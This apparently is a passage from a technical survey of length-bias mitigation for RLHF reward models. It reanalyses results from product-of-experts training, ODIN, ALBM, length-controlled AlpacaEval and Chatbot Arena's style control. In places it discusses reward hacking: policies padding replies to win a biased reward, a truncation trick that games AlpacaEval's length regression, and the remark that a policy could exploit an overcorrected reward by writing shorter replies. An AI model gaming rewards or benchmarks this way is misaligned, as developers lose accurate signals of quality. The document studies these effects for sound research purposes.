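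Weighting helps little when the bias-only model can rule out a wrong answer but can't identify the right one. Clark and colleagues built such a case by adding a token that matched the label only 3% of the time. The bias-only model could exclude one of the three labels and gave the other two about 50% each. Nearly every example then had the same weight, and accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training. The product of experts, which uses the bias-only model's whole distribution, including the excluded label, reached 77.3%.

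This failure cannot occur with a preference pair, because there are only two possible outcomes and excluding one settles the other. It could return if annotators pick the best of three or more replies, because length might rule out the shortest without helping to choose among the rest. On pairs, the more relevant weakness is that weighting over-compensates, as the plain product does. Weighting reached 69.8%, below both ensembles, on the synthetic data with a token that was reliable only in some examples.

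Several reward-model experiments have used weights. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for questions about images alongside a copy that received only the text. They weighted each pair by the text-only model's loss divided by the sum of both models' losses, and removed the text-only model after training. Across three preference datasets, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on the dataset used for training and rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on the other two. In best-of-64 selection with one training set, the weighted model's picks scored 44.5 on a visual question benchmark, and the ordinary reward model's picks scored 39.9. The language model scored 43.4 without selection.

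A text-only model is a well-chosen shortcut for that task because it cannot check anything against the picture. Wang and colleagues got much worse results from weighting by length alone. They gave a pair less weight the longer its chosen reply was relative to the rejected one. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 42.0% to 72.0% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate, but fell from 87.6% to 46.3% when the correct answer was more elaborate. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped by 9.4 points. This was a single run, and they matched the scale of the weights to another method instead of tuning it. They note that a gentler setting might do better. Still, the run shows how easily weighting can turn a preference for long replies into one for short replies.

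*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) puts the weight inside the Bradley-Terry formula instead. It multiplies the score difference by a factor that shrinks when the chosen reply shows strong signs of a cognitive bias, so the pair counts as weaker evidence. The paper tunes the factor's two settings on validation data.

### What a reward-model run would need

No published reward model appears to have been trained with a learned mixin and then used without its bias-only part. Shen and colleagues discard the bias-only model but do not learn a weight for it, while Bu and colleagues learn a weight but keep the length score. The case for using the method on preference pairs therefore rests on results from classifiers and on the arithmetic above.

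A first run could use a calibrated, frozen word counter and compute g from the prompt. The main design decision is how to keep g from collapsing to zero. One option is to fit g before the main model exists, by minimising −log σ(g · Δbias) over the preference pairs, and then freeze it. No other model is then present to absorb the bias and drive g to zero, so no entropy penalty is needed. The result is a plain product of the main model and a bias-only model whose length slope depends on the prompt. Because g stays positive, the bias-only model cannot represent a preference for short replies on some prompts, so the main model would learn that preference and keep it. The drawback is that the fitted slopes also include any quality that goes with length.

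If g trains with the main model instead, the developer has to choose a penalty strength, and needs a development set, such as RM-Bench, in which the longer answer is not reliably the correct one. The developer could sensibly pick the setting at which accuracy is about the same whether the correct answer is the plainer or the more elaborate one, provided that accuracy does not fall when both answers have the same style. The length-only weighting of Wang and colleagues would fail this test in the opposite direction from an ordinary reward model, by being less accurate when the correct answer is the more elaborate one. The developer also needs to monitor general accuracy, because when Li, Cheng and colleagues set the strength of their own debiasing term too high, the measured bias almost vanished but accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply. The final evaluation would need a different benchmark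 from the one used to choose the penalty strength, to avoid repeating the flaw in the original entropy-penalty results.

The most important comparison is between the learned g and a constant weight. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned a constant between 0.4 and 5 when they moved their inference classifiers to new datasets, and a constant is much harder to get wrong than a network output. If the learned g does not beat the best constant over several random seeds, it is not worth the added complexity. The developer should also record the average g for each type of prompt. Values near zero everywhere mean that the main model has probably learned the length bias, and values of 4 or 5 suggest that it is penalizing length.

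## Two published runs: a separate length model and a length head

The learned mixin has no published results on preference pairs, but two groups have trained reward models with the plain sum of scores, discarded the bias-only part and trained policies on what remained. Shen and colleagues published their run at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in December 2023. *ODIN* appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Both groups used 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old, so the effects may differ in size in current reward models.

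### The recipe with a separate model

Shen and colleagues used two datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of human comparisons of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and rm-static is drawn from it. Their procedure has six steps.

1. Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter language model on 52,000 instructions and a set of multi-turn dialogues.
2. Turn the result into the main model by adding a linear layer that outputs one score.
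3. Build the bias-only model the same way from BLOOMZ, a pretrained language model, in its 560-million-parameter version.
4. Give both models the same prompts and replies, but add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings that the bias-only model receives.
5. Combine the two scores and update both models on the pairwise loss.
6. Discard the bias-only model and run PPO on the main model's score.

In PPO they sampled four replies to each prompt, capped replies at 512 tokens, and normalised and clipped the reward.

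Anyone repeating the run would have to guess at several settings. The combination formula does not work as written, and the listed learning rates (8 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶) do not match the threefold ratio given in the text. Shen and colleagues also do not report the variance of the noise that is meant to stop the small model from learning content.

### Shorter replies and a modest preference

They ran PPO from three starting policies: BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. An outside reward model built on GPT-J, an older open language model, also scored the replies. The table compares each starting policy with the results of PPO on an ordinary reward model and on the debiased main model.

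| Policy and prompts | Length: start / ordinary / debiased | GPT-J score: start / ordinary / debiased |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, HH-RLHF | 502 / 513 / 507 | 0.162 / 0.174 / 0.167 |
| LLaMA, HH-RLHF | 468 / 503 / 485 | 0.174 / 0.196 / 0.172 |
| Alpaca, HH-RLHF | 513 / 689 / 586 | 0.191 / 0.241 / 0.221 |
| BLOOMZ, rm-static | 494 / 517 / 501 | 0.164 / 0.241 / 0.239 |
| LLaMA, rm-static | 473 / 513 / 489 | 0.182 / 0.262 / 0.249 |
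| Alpaca, rm-static | 532 / 721 / 617 | 0.193 / 0.291 / 0.289 |

The lengths are almost certainly in characters, because most of the Alpaca averages exceed the 512-token cap and a sample reply with a listed length of 294 has 294 characters. The drop from 689 to 586 is therefore fewer than 20 words, but it still removed 59% of the growth that ordinary PPO had caused, compared with 55% on rm-static. Shen and colleagues report that length kept rising throughout ordinary PPO, while with the debiased reward it rose slightly and then levelled off.

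Only the Alpaca policy is a substantial test of the method. Ordinary PPO lengthened the BLOOMZ and LLaMA policies' outputs by just 2% to 8%, so there was little lengthening to correct.

The reward models' Spearman (rank) correlation between score and length fell from 0.387 to 0.235 for BLOOMZ, but only from 0.263 to 0.242 for LLaMA and from 0.179 to 0.135 for Alpaca. Among the ordinary reward models, Alpaca's had the weakest correlation, yet the policy trained with it grew by far the most in length. A correlation measured on existing replies was evidently a poor guide to how much PPO would lengthen new ones.

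Human annotators preferred the debiased Alpaca policy to the ordinary PPO policy 57.5% of the time, with ties counting as half a win. GPT-4 preferred it 59.6% of the time and AlpacaFarm, an automated evaluation platform, 61.4%. Judges often favour longer replies, but the debiased policy wrote shorter ones, so length bias is unlikely to explain the result. Sampling error might explain the human figure. Shen and colleagues say they used a limited number of samples but don't give the number. With 100 comparisons and no ties, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points.

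Ordinary PPO was also a weak baseline. People preferred the debiased policy to the starting policy only 54.2% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two human win rates imply that people would have preferred the starting policy to the ordinary PPO policy about 53% of the time. Most of the debiased policy's advantage over ordinary PPO may therefore come from not making the starting policy worse.

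GPT-J's reward model, however, scored the debiased policy slightly below the ordinary one in all six comparisons. For Alpaca on HH-RLHF, the scores were 0.221 and 0.241. GPT-J's model could also have a length bias, but it does not reward length alone. Shen and colleagues trained another Alpaca policy on the bias-only model's score, and its replies averaged 684 characters on HH-RLHF, about as long as ordinary PPO's. GPT-J's model gave that policy 0.148, below the starting policy's 0.191. The debiased policy may therefore have lost some useful content.

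Shen and colleagues conclude that their method raised reward scores while shortening replies. That holds for the BLOOMZ policy on most of the reward models they used for evaluation. For LLaMA, all five reward models scored the debiased policy lower than the ordinary one on both sets of prompts. For Alpaca, the differences were small and mixed.

### How much more than length the small model learned

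The accuracy figures raise a harder problem. The table combines an ablation on BLOOMZ, meant to show what each part of the method contributes, with an experiment on model size. Quoted labels are the original ones, and "PoE" stands for product of experts.

| Run | Bias-only model's accuracy | Main model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | – | 66.9% |
| "w/o PoE" | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| "w/o Input Noise" | 66.6% | 67.5% |
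| Size experiment, 560M | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| Size experiment, 1.7B | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| Size experiment, 3B | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| Size experiment, 7.1B | 66.7% | 67.5% |

The ablation labels cannot be right. The row labeled "w/o" product of experts lists a bias-only model, which such a run would not have, and no row shows the complete method. If "w/o" should read "with", the rows add the components one at a time, and the complete method improves on ordinary training by 0.6 points.

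Under either reading, a bias-only model with about 66.7% accuracy had learned much more than length. Always picking the longer reply would be about 58% accurate on the rm-static test pairs that Zhao and colleagues used. The bias-only model was almost 9 points more accurate than that and nearly matched the ordinary reward model.

The main model's accuracy on its own rose slightly. It should have fallen sharply if the bias-only model had captured almost everything an ordinary reward model learns, because the main model would have had little left to learn. The simplest explanation is that both networks learned much the same thing. The shared loss allows each network to supply half of every score difference, for instance. Both would then rank the replies exactly as their sum does, and discarding one would remove no bias. Halving the score could also weaken PPO and so shorten replies, but normalising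 the reward should cancel that effect.

In the size experiment, the 7.1-billion-parameter row almost reproduces the ablation, while the 560-million-parameter row is 10 points lower. It is unclear whether the main model changed size along with the bias-only model. If the main model stayed at 7 billion parameters, pairing it with the recommended small model cut its accuracy to 57.1%, no better than picking the longer reply. If both models changed size, the ablation may have used a bias-only model as large as the main one, contrary to the recipe. No row shows a 560-million-parameter bias-only model learning only length while the main model keeps its accuracy.

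The policy trained on the bias-only score gives further evidence that the main models still rewarded much of what the bias-only model rewarded. On rm-static, its replies averaged 713 characters, and GPT-J's model rated them below the starting policy's. Yet the debiased LLaMA reward model scored this policy 3.85 and the policy trained on a debiased reward 3.43. The debiased BLOOMZ reward model scored them 1.23 and 0.97, respectively. On HH-RLHF prompts, the LLaMA model again scored the bias-only policy highest, but the BLOOMZ model scored it lowest of the three PPO-trained Alpaca policies.

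The Alpaca replies were shorter, but these numbers do not show that separating length from content was the cause. Joint training with a second network may have changed the main model in some other way. Shen and colleagues say that the method only alleviates length bias.

### ODIN's two heads

*ODIN* replaces the second network with a second output. An ordinary reward model ends in a linear layer that turns the network's final representation h into one score. ODIN's final layer produces two:

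quality score = w_Q · h and length score = w_L · h.

Training fits the sum of the two score differences to the labels. Since two added linear heads are equivalent to a single head with weights w_Q + w_L, the labels cannot separate them, and the penalties have to do all the dividing. With ρ for the Pearson correlation across a batch of replies, the length penalty is

|ρ(quality score, tokens)| − ρ(length score, tokens).

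The correlation penalty reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. The training code applies it once to the chosen replies in the batch and once to the rejected ones. An orthogonality penalty, |w_Q · w_L|, pushes the two weight vectors towards a right angle. Both penalties have a strength of 1 in the main runs.

Orthogonal weights alone would not make the scores independent. Suppose one entry of h tracks the number of tokens, another tracks the number of worked examples, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. A head that uses only the first entry and a head that uses only the second have orthogonal weights, but their scores still have a correlation of 0.5, which the correlation penalty has to remove.

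A quality head with all its weights at zero would minimise its part of both penalties. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues apply weight normalisation, which represents each weight vector as a direction and a separate magnitude.

*ODIN* uses OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations with human rankings. It turns each ranking of k replies into k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which gave 22,065 pairs for the reward model. The researchers then trained policies on 7,494 prompts. The reward model and the policies started from Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Llama 2.

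### A correlation near zero and a remaining preference for length

The table gives results on held-out pairs, where the chosen reply was longer 66% of the time. The last two columns split accuracy by which reply was longer.

| Reward model | Pearson correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen reply longer | Accuracy, chosen reply shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
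| ODIN, length penalty only | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN, both penalties | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The bias no longer shows up in the correlations. For the version with both penalties, the Spearman and Kendall rank correlations are also within 0.01 of zero, although training penalised only the Pearson correlation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality head keeps most of its accuracy without exploiting length.

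The accuracy columns contradict this. When the shorter reply was the better one, the quality head still picked the wrong reply more than half of the time. Taking the 66% share, it chose the longer reply in

0.66 × 82.4% + 0.34 × 54.6% = 73%

of pairs. The same calculation gives 78% for the ordinary model. People chose the longer reply in 66% of pairs, so the debiased score still favoured length more often than the annotators did.

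Both results can be true because the correlation mixes replies to different prompts. Suppose the replies to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 0.5 and 1.5, while the replies to another have 300 and 400 tokens and score 0 and 1. The correlation between score and length across all four replies is zero, even though the longer reply to each prompt scores one point higher.

A network can reach such a solution by lowering its scores for prompts that usually attract long answers. The Bradley-Terry loss permits this because score differences within each prompt stay the same. The adjustment does not help the policy, which chooses among replies to the same prompt. Applying the penalty separately to chosen and rejected replies does not rule out the adjustment. Lamparth and colleagues note more generally that a shift that depends only on the prompt changes a reward's measured reliance on a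 feature but leaves the best policy unchanged. The published results do not establish that ODIN made this adjustment, but it would explain the pattern. Centring scores and lengths within each prompt before calculating the correlation would stop the adjustment from affecting the penalty.

Batch size also limits how precise the penalty can be. Even if score and length are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of 128 replies typically differs from zero by about 0.09. Part of the training signal is therefore noise, and smaller batches add more.

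### ODIN's policies

The policy results are stronger than the reward-model results, largely because the comparison controls for length. GPT-4 compared each policy's replies with Vicuna-7B's on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The win score is

50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / prompts,

so 40% wins and 20% losses give 70, and equal wins and losses give 50. To offset GPT-4's preference for long replies, *ODIN* plots the score against average reply length for a large number of training runs. It then compares the best score that each method achieves at each length.

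The runs used two training algorithms, PPO and ReMax, a simpler method that needs less memory. With both, the curve for policies trained on ODIN's quality score was higher at every average length from 210 tokens up. Vicuna-7B averaged 220 tokens. The ordinary reward model had the advantage of a wider search, because its curve included runs with a length penalty and runs with reward clipping, which caps the reward for any one reply.

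The search also showed that a biased reward is difficult to fix during policy training. A stronger KL penalty kept replies short but lowered the win score. Smaller PPO updates raised the best scores by around 2.5 points without reward clipping, but the benefit was inconsistent with clipping. Subtracting a fixed amount per token helped, though less than ODIN. The researchers found no simple rule for choosing these settings together.

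The curves show the best results from many runs, so they overstate what a typical run achieves. With 300 prompts, the standard error of a single win score can be almost 6 points, and picking the highest score at each length favours runs that scored well by chance. The baseline had more chances to benefit from this, so it probably does not explain ODIN's lead. But the same prompts were used to select the runs and evaluate them, so ODIN's gain on fresh prompts could be smaller.

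A human study used policies from these curves, comparing ODIN's with ones of similar average length that were trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Eight college students rated 90 comparisons each, on 60 prompts per group, with at least three ratings for every comparison. They preferred ODIN's policies in all five match-ups, at average lengths between 230 and 260 tokens, and *ODIN* reports the largest advantage at 260. The instructions asked raters to value efficiency and brevity. Matching average lengths only limits the effect of this instruction, because one policy can still give long replies only to the prompts that need them. That would be a real improvement, and raters with these instructions would be particularly likely to notice it.

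In one example, the policies were asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The policy trained with ODIN corrected the sum in 18 tokens. The policy trained with PPO on an ordinary reward and a length penalty used 69 tokens, repeating the correction and offering further help.

Scores on standard benchmarks changed little. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 32.7% for Vicuna-7B to 34.6% with ODIN and to between 33.7% and 33.9% with the ordinary reward. On the other three tests, which cover reasoning and general knowledge, almost all policies stayed within a point of Vicuna-7B. At 260 tokens, the ordinary policy scored slightly higher than ODIN's on two of the four tests, although *ODIN* describes its policies as better at every length.

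### Cost, control and evidence

| | Shen and colleagues | *ODIN* |
|---|---|---|
| Extra parameters in training | 560 million | About 4,000 |
| Extra cost in policy training | None | None |
| What ties the bias-only part to length | Small size, input noise and a higher learning rate | Correlation with the token count |
| Settings to choose | Model size, noise level, learning rate | Two penalty strengths |
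| Evidence on policies | Three starting policies, one opponent per comparison | Many runs with two algorithms, compared at equal length |

Training compute is a weak reason to choose between the two methods. The separate length model adds about 8% to the parameters during reward-model training and none afterwards. Li and colleagues trained a product-of-experts baseline on an 8-billion-parameter model in 55 minutes, compared with 50 for ordinary training. Tuning effort matters more, and ODIN has the advantage there because its researchers left both penalty strengths at 1 without much searching, while the separate-model recipe has no published noise level to start from.

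The designs differ most in what the developer controls. Shen and colleagues never give the bias-only model a token count, so it can learn any easy pattern, including formatting and tone. That would be useful if the developer did not know which shortcuts the data contained, but it also allowed the model to learn the quality signal, as its accuracy shows. ODIN targets length explicitly, and a developer can measure whether the quality score still correlates with length. The effects of bold text and lists stay in that score unless they correlate with length, and the developer would need another head and penalty for each.

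ODIN's length head is trained to correlate with length, but its score can also carry some information about quality. The published accuracy and correlation figures cover only the quality head, so they don't measure how much of that information the length head holds. A developer could check by testing the length head on pairs of equal-length responses before discarding it.

ODIN gives better evidence about policies because it compares them at equal length, which separates better replies from longer ones. Neither run isolates the effect of removing the length score, the step that defines the method. That would require training one policy on the sum of both scores and another on the main score alone, with everything else the same. Shen and colleagues instead compared their main model with a separately trained ordinary reward model, as did ODIN. Any difference could therefore come from how the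 penalties or the second network changed the shared training, rather than from removing the length score.

### Later comparisons

No independent group appears to have repeated either run exactly as published. Most later evidence comes from teams that used one of the methods as a baseline for their own, and these teams have less reason to tune the baseline carefully.

Zhao and colleagues tested ODIN on two newer models. It reduced the accuracy gap between pairs with a longer chosen reply and pairs with a shorter one from 24 to 19 points on Qwen2.5-7B and from 33 to 20 points on Gemma2-9B. As in the original data, ODIN reduced the preference for length within pairs, but much of it remained.

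The gains in policies were small. The results below are for policies trained with DPO on pairs relabelled by the reward models. The win rate is against the starting model, and MT-Bench scores replies in two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 58.6% | 254 | 4.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 58.9% | 244 | 4.53 |
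| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 57.4% | 267 | 3.53 |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 58.0% | 214 | 3.81 |

ODIN cut length by a fifth for Gemma with no loss of quality, but changed very little for Qwen. In best-of-8 selection, Zhao and colleagues found that ODIN mainly moved the choice from long replies to medium-length ones, without increasing the share of short ones. A linear correction would tend to have this effect, given the length curve they fitted.

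Li and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison for the separate-model design. Their own method trains the reward model to make it harder for a separate head to predict which reply is longer. They ran PPO on two Llama 3 policies with several reward models, including a product-of-experts baseline that they attribute to Shen and colleagues. The closest thing to an ordinary control is Skywork's public reward model, which has the same 8-billion-parameter architecture. Each table cell shows the result for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first, then for a Llama 3 8B policy with no earlier preference training.

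| Reward model | Average over nine benchmarks | MT-Bench win rate against the starting policy | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, ordinary | 63.3 / 56.9 | 51.3% / 49.4% | 13.2% / 3.9% |
| Product of experts | 63.1 / 57.9 | 51.3% / 48.8% | 11.4% / 3.3% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 66.2 / 59.3 | 56.9% / 56.3% | 19.7% / 5.5% |

The product of experts did not consistently outperform the ordinary reward model, and it did slightly worse on the length-controlled test with both policies.

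This is weaker evidence against the original recipe than it looks. Li and colleagues' baseline may not follow the recipe, because they describe Shen and colleagues' method as a second head that predicts a length score, which is closer to ODIN than to a separate 560-million-parameter network. Their training data is also a poor match for the method, because the chosen replies were shorter on average.

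Zheng and colleagues' comparison on mathematical solutions is similarly discouraging, since the older method raised average accuracy for only one of three language models. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature or overcorrecting.

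## Dropping the bias-only model before reinforcement learning: what is lost

Neither published run isolated the effect of discarding the bias-only score, so a first estimate of what is lost has to come from how the ensemble combines the two models' scores. Keeping both models would reproduce an ordinary reward model, so discarding the bias-only model removes everything it predicted, including any predictions the developer wanted to keep.

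### What goes with the length score

In the earlier example of annotators who like both quality and length, the length-only model learned a slope of 0.77 for each standard deviation of length. Of this, 0.5 came from the annotators' liking for length and 0.27 from the better content that longer replies tended to have. Part of the 0.5 can come from annotators who mistake padding for effort, and the rest from annotators who want the extra detail. If those parts are 0.3 and 0.2, only about two-fifths of the discarded slope is bias.

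Suppose an extra passage makes a reply one standard deviation longer and 0.2 points better, before counting readers' wish for detail. Counting that wish, the passage is worth 0.4 points. The main model alone scores it at 0.2 − 0.27 = −0.07, so training pushes the policy to leave it out.

A developer cannot separate the 0.3 from the 0.2 using preference labels alone, because both appear as the same tendency to pick the longer reply. The developer would need other evidence, such as whether the user asked for detail.

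Annotators' preference for detail also varies by prompt. The main model loses the overall preference but keeps the differences between prompts, because a bias-only model that counts words subtracts the same amount per word everywhere. Suppose the preference for length is 0.7 on tutorial requests and 0.3 on factual questions. Subtracting 0.77 leaves −0.07 and −0.47, so the main model still penalizes length less in tutorials than in factual answers. Differences between prompts in the preference for layout are kept in the same way.

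With a learned mixin, the bias-only model also captures this contrast. Dropping the model therefore removes more, including whatever part of the contrast reflects what readers want.

### What remains in the main model

A main model trained this way still encodes the feature it was supposed to stop using. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined BERT classifiers, each trained with a product of experts, debiased focal loss or a third method. They froze each BERT model and trained a probe (a linear classifier) to detect the bias feature from the model's internal representation of a sentence pair. One probe had to tell whether every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first.

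They scored each probe by compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the answers without the representation divided by the number needed with it. A value of 1 means the representation saved no bits, and higher values mean the feature was easier to extract. The table gives averages over five runs on MNLI. The last column is accuracy on sentence pairs whose shared words wrongly suggest entailment.

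| Training | Compression | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT, no fine-tuning | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap features as bias-only model | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Product of experts, small BERT as bias-only model | 4.2 | 73.1% |
| Debiased focal loss, small BERT as bias-only model | 4.9 | 74.0% |

The debiased classifiers relied less on word overlap for their answers, but the probe extracted overlap from them more easily. Raising γ in the focal loss from 1 to 4 made overlap even easier to extract, as measured by compression.

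The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On SNLI, another inference dataset, the product of experts raised compression from 4.6 to about 5.0, an increase within the variation between runs, and two of the other debiased models had lower compression than the model trained ordinarily. Gains in robustness correlated positively with gains in compression in six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, but each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models.

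The formula for the optimum suggests a reason, although Mendelson and Belinkov did not test it. The main model can offset the bias-only model's log-odds only if it can compute the bias feature, so a main model that reaches q − 0.27 × l has to represent l.

A developer should expect a probe to find information about length in a debiased reward model, but this does not mean that the score rewards length. Mendelson and Belinkov say that making a bias easier to extract is not necessarily bad, and a reward model needs information about length to judge whether a reply obeys a request for one sentence. The information becomes a risk if the developer later fine-tunes the main model on new preference pairs without a bias-only model, because the main model can probably use it to relearn the length bonus quickly.

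### ALBM: restoring the length score by prompt

Bu and colleagues argue that methods which strip out length also strip out preferences that people really have. Their alternative, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), has a quality head and a length head like ODIN's, plus a third linear head that receives only the prompt and sets a weight g. The reward is

reward = quality score + g(prompt) × length score,

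and all three heads stay in place during PPO. The paper describes no constraint on the sign of g, so the reward can favour short replies on some prompts, which a learned mixin's positive weight does not allow.

Training combines four terms:

- the usual preference loss on the combined reward;
- a separate preference loss for each of the quality and length heads;
- ODIN's correlation penalty;
- ODIN's orthogonality penalty.

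ALBM differs from a product of experts mainly in using separate losses. ODIN fits only the sum of its two scores to the labels, so the quality head need not learn signal that the length head picks up. ALBM also trains the quality head to predict the labels by itself, so less of the quality signal should end up only in the length head.

Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna-7B. They compared ALBM with ODIN and with ordinary training on data balanced by length. They report failure rates for two groups of test pairs, which they call length-sensitive and length-neutral.

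| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with length | Failures, "length-sensitive" | Failures, "length-neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Read at face value, ODIN fails on the questions where length matters to people, and ALBM repairs much of the damage.

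### How far the ALBM results go

The names of the two groups are misleading. According to an appendix, a pair is length-neutral if the chosen reply was the shorter one and length-sensitive otherwise, so the split depends on which reply won, not on what the prompt called for. Even if annotators ignored length completely, about half of the pairs would be classed as length-sensitive. Two pairs of replies to the same prompt could also fall into different groups.

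Any model that relies less on length will fail more often when the longer reply won. A model that ignored length and picked the better reply 58% of the time would fail on about 42% of each group. ODIN's failure rates of 45% and 39% are close to that, so they mostly reflect low overall accuracy.

Two further calculations make the comparison fairer. The first is how often each model picked the longer reply, which can be worked out because the ordinary model's figures imply that the longer reply won about 59% of the test pairs. The second is each model's average accuracy across the pairs the longer reply won and the pairs it lost, with the two groups weighted equally. Always picking the longer reply would score 50% on this measure.

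| Reward model | Picked the longer reply | Accuracy, groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 58.2% |
| Balanced data | 48% | 59.2% |
| ODIN | 48% | 57.9% |
| ALBM | 60% | 61.5% |

ALBM chose the longer reply about as often as people did. It also leads by more than two points when length cannot help on average, so its advantage does not come only from using length again. ODIN did no better than ordinary training on this measure. Discarding its length head may have also removed information about quality, but the penalties could instead have harmed the shared network, or Bu and colleagues may have tuned ODIN poorly. ODIN lost about one point of accuracy in its own experiments and more than four here.

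It is unclear how much of the gain comes from letting the weight vary by prompt, because two controls are missing, ALBM's quality head alone and ODIN with its length score added back at a constant weight. Bu and colleagues offer some direct evidence, though from only four categories of Reddit questions. They lengthened the chosen replies and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and took the difference in accuracy as the effect of length. Across the four categories, this effect tracked the correlation between length and human ratings more closely for ALBM than for the other models.

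ALBM also lost its accuracy advantage over ordinary training in three of four tests. It was more accurate on comparisons from rm-static (65.1% against 63.4%) but less accurate on Stack (59.1% against 60.7%), with Llama 3 8B as the base model (63.3% against 64.5%) and with Vicuna-13B (62.9% against 63.3%). It beat ODIN in all four.

GPT-4o compared each policy's replies after PPO with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses.

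| Policy | Average length | All prompts | "Length-sensitive" | "Length-neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 198 | 16 / 34 / 50 | 12 / 36 / 52 | 20 / 32 / 48 |
| Ordinary reward | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45 | 20 / 24 / 56 | 30 / 36 / 34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31 | 26 / 34 / 40 | 30 / 48 / 22 |
| ALBM | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 34 / 40 / 26 |

ALBM's policy is the only one that won more often than it lost. Its replies were shorter than its opponent's, so any bias GPT-4o has toward longer replies does not explain the result, but chance might. Every percentage within the two groups is even, which suggests 50 prompts in each. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least as large as 37 wins to 28 losses would occur about a third of the time.

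ODIN's policy roughly tied with the ordinary policy while writing replies a fifth shorter, which some users would consider an improvement. The policy trained on balanced data is the clearest case of overcorrection, since its replies were much shorter than before PPO and lost to the ordinary policy's. Lamparth and colleagues list this paper as one of five in their survey where true reward fell in some setting.

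Responses grew about half as much in length with ALBM as with the ordinary reward. Bu and colleagues give one average length per policy, which doesn't show whether the extra words went to the prompts that needed them.

### The same step in evaluation

Designers of chatbot leaderboards face the same problem, and they also fit a length term and then set it aside. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare a chatbot's replies to 805 instructions with a baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The log-odds that chatbot m beats baseline b on an instruction are the sum of

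- θ_m − θ_b, the difference in the two chatbots' overall strength;
- φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation);
- (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ, where γ stands for the difficulty of the instruction.

The length-controlled win rate is the average of the probabilities that result from setting the second term to zero. It estimates how often the chatbot would win if its replies were the same length as the baseline's.

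In this regression, the strength term is a single number per chatbot, so it cannot learn how the length of individual replies affects the verdict. This is an advantage over a reward-model ensemble, where the main model receives the whole reply and can learn that effect.

The correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model to be concise or to be as detailed as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which relies on human votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 chatbots, although the evidence for this increase was borderline (p = 0.07).

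The length correction also opened a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except where a reply was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the chatbot would do well at equal length. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a weak penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the chatbot before length, reduced the win rate to 12.2%. A policy could exploit an overcorrected reward similarly, by writing shorter replies.

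Chatbot Arena applies the idea to more features. Its style control, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry regression that produces the ratings, one each for length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two replies' values divided by their sum, then normalised. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520.

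| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has the largest effect of the four terms in the regression. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when length is left out, because replies with lists tend to be long. With all four terms included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from sixth place to fourth, GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh, and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth.

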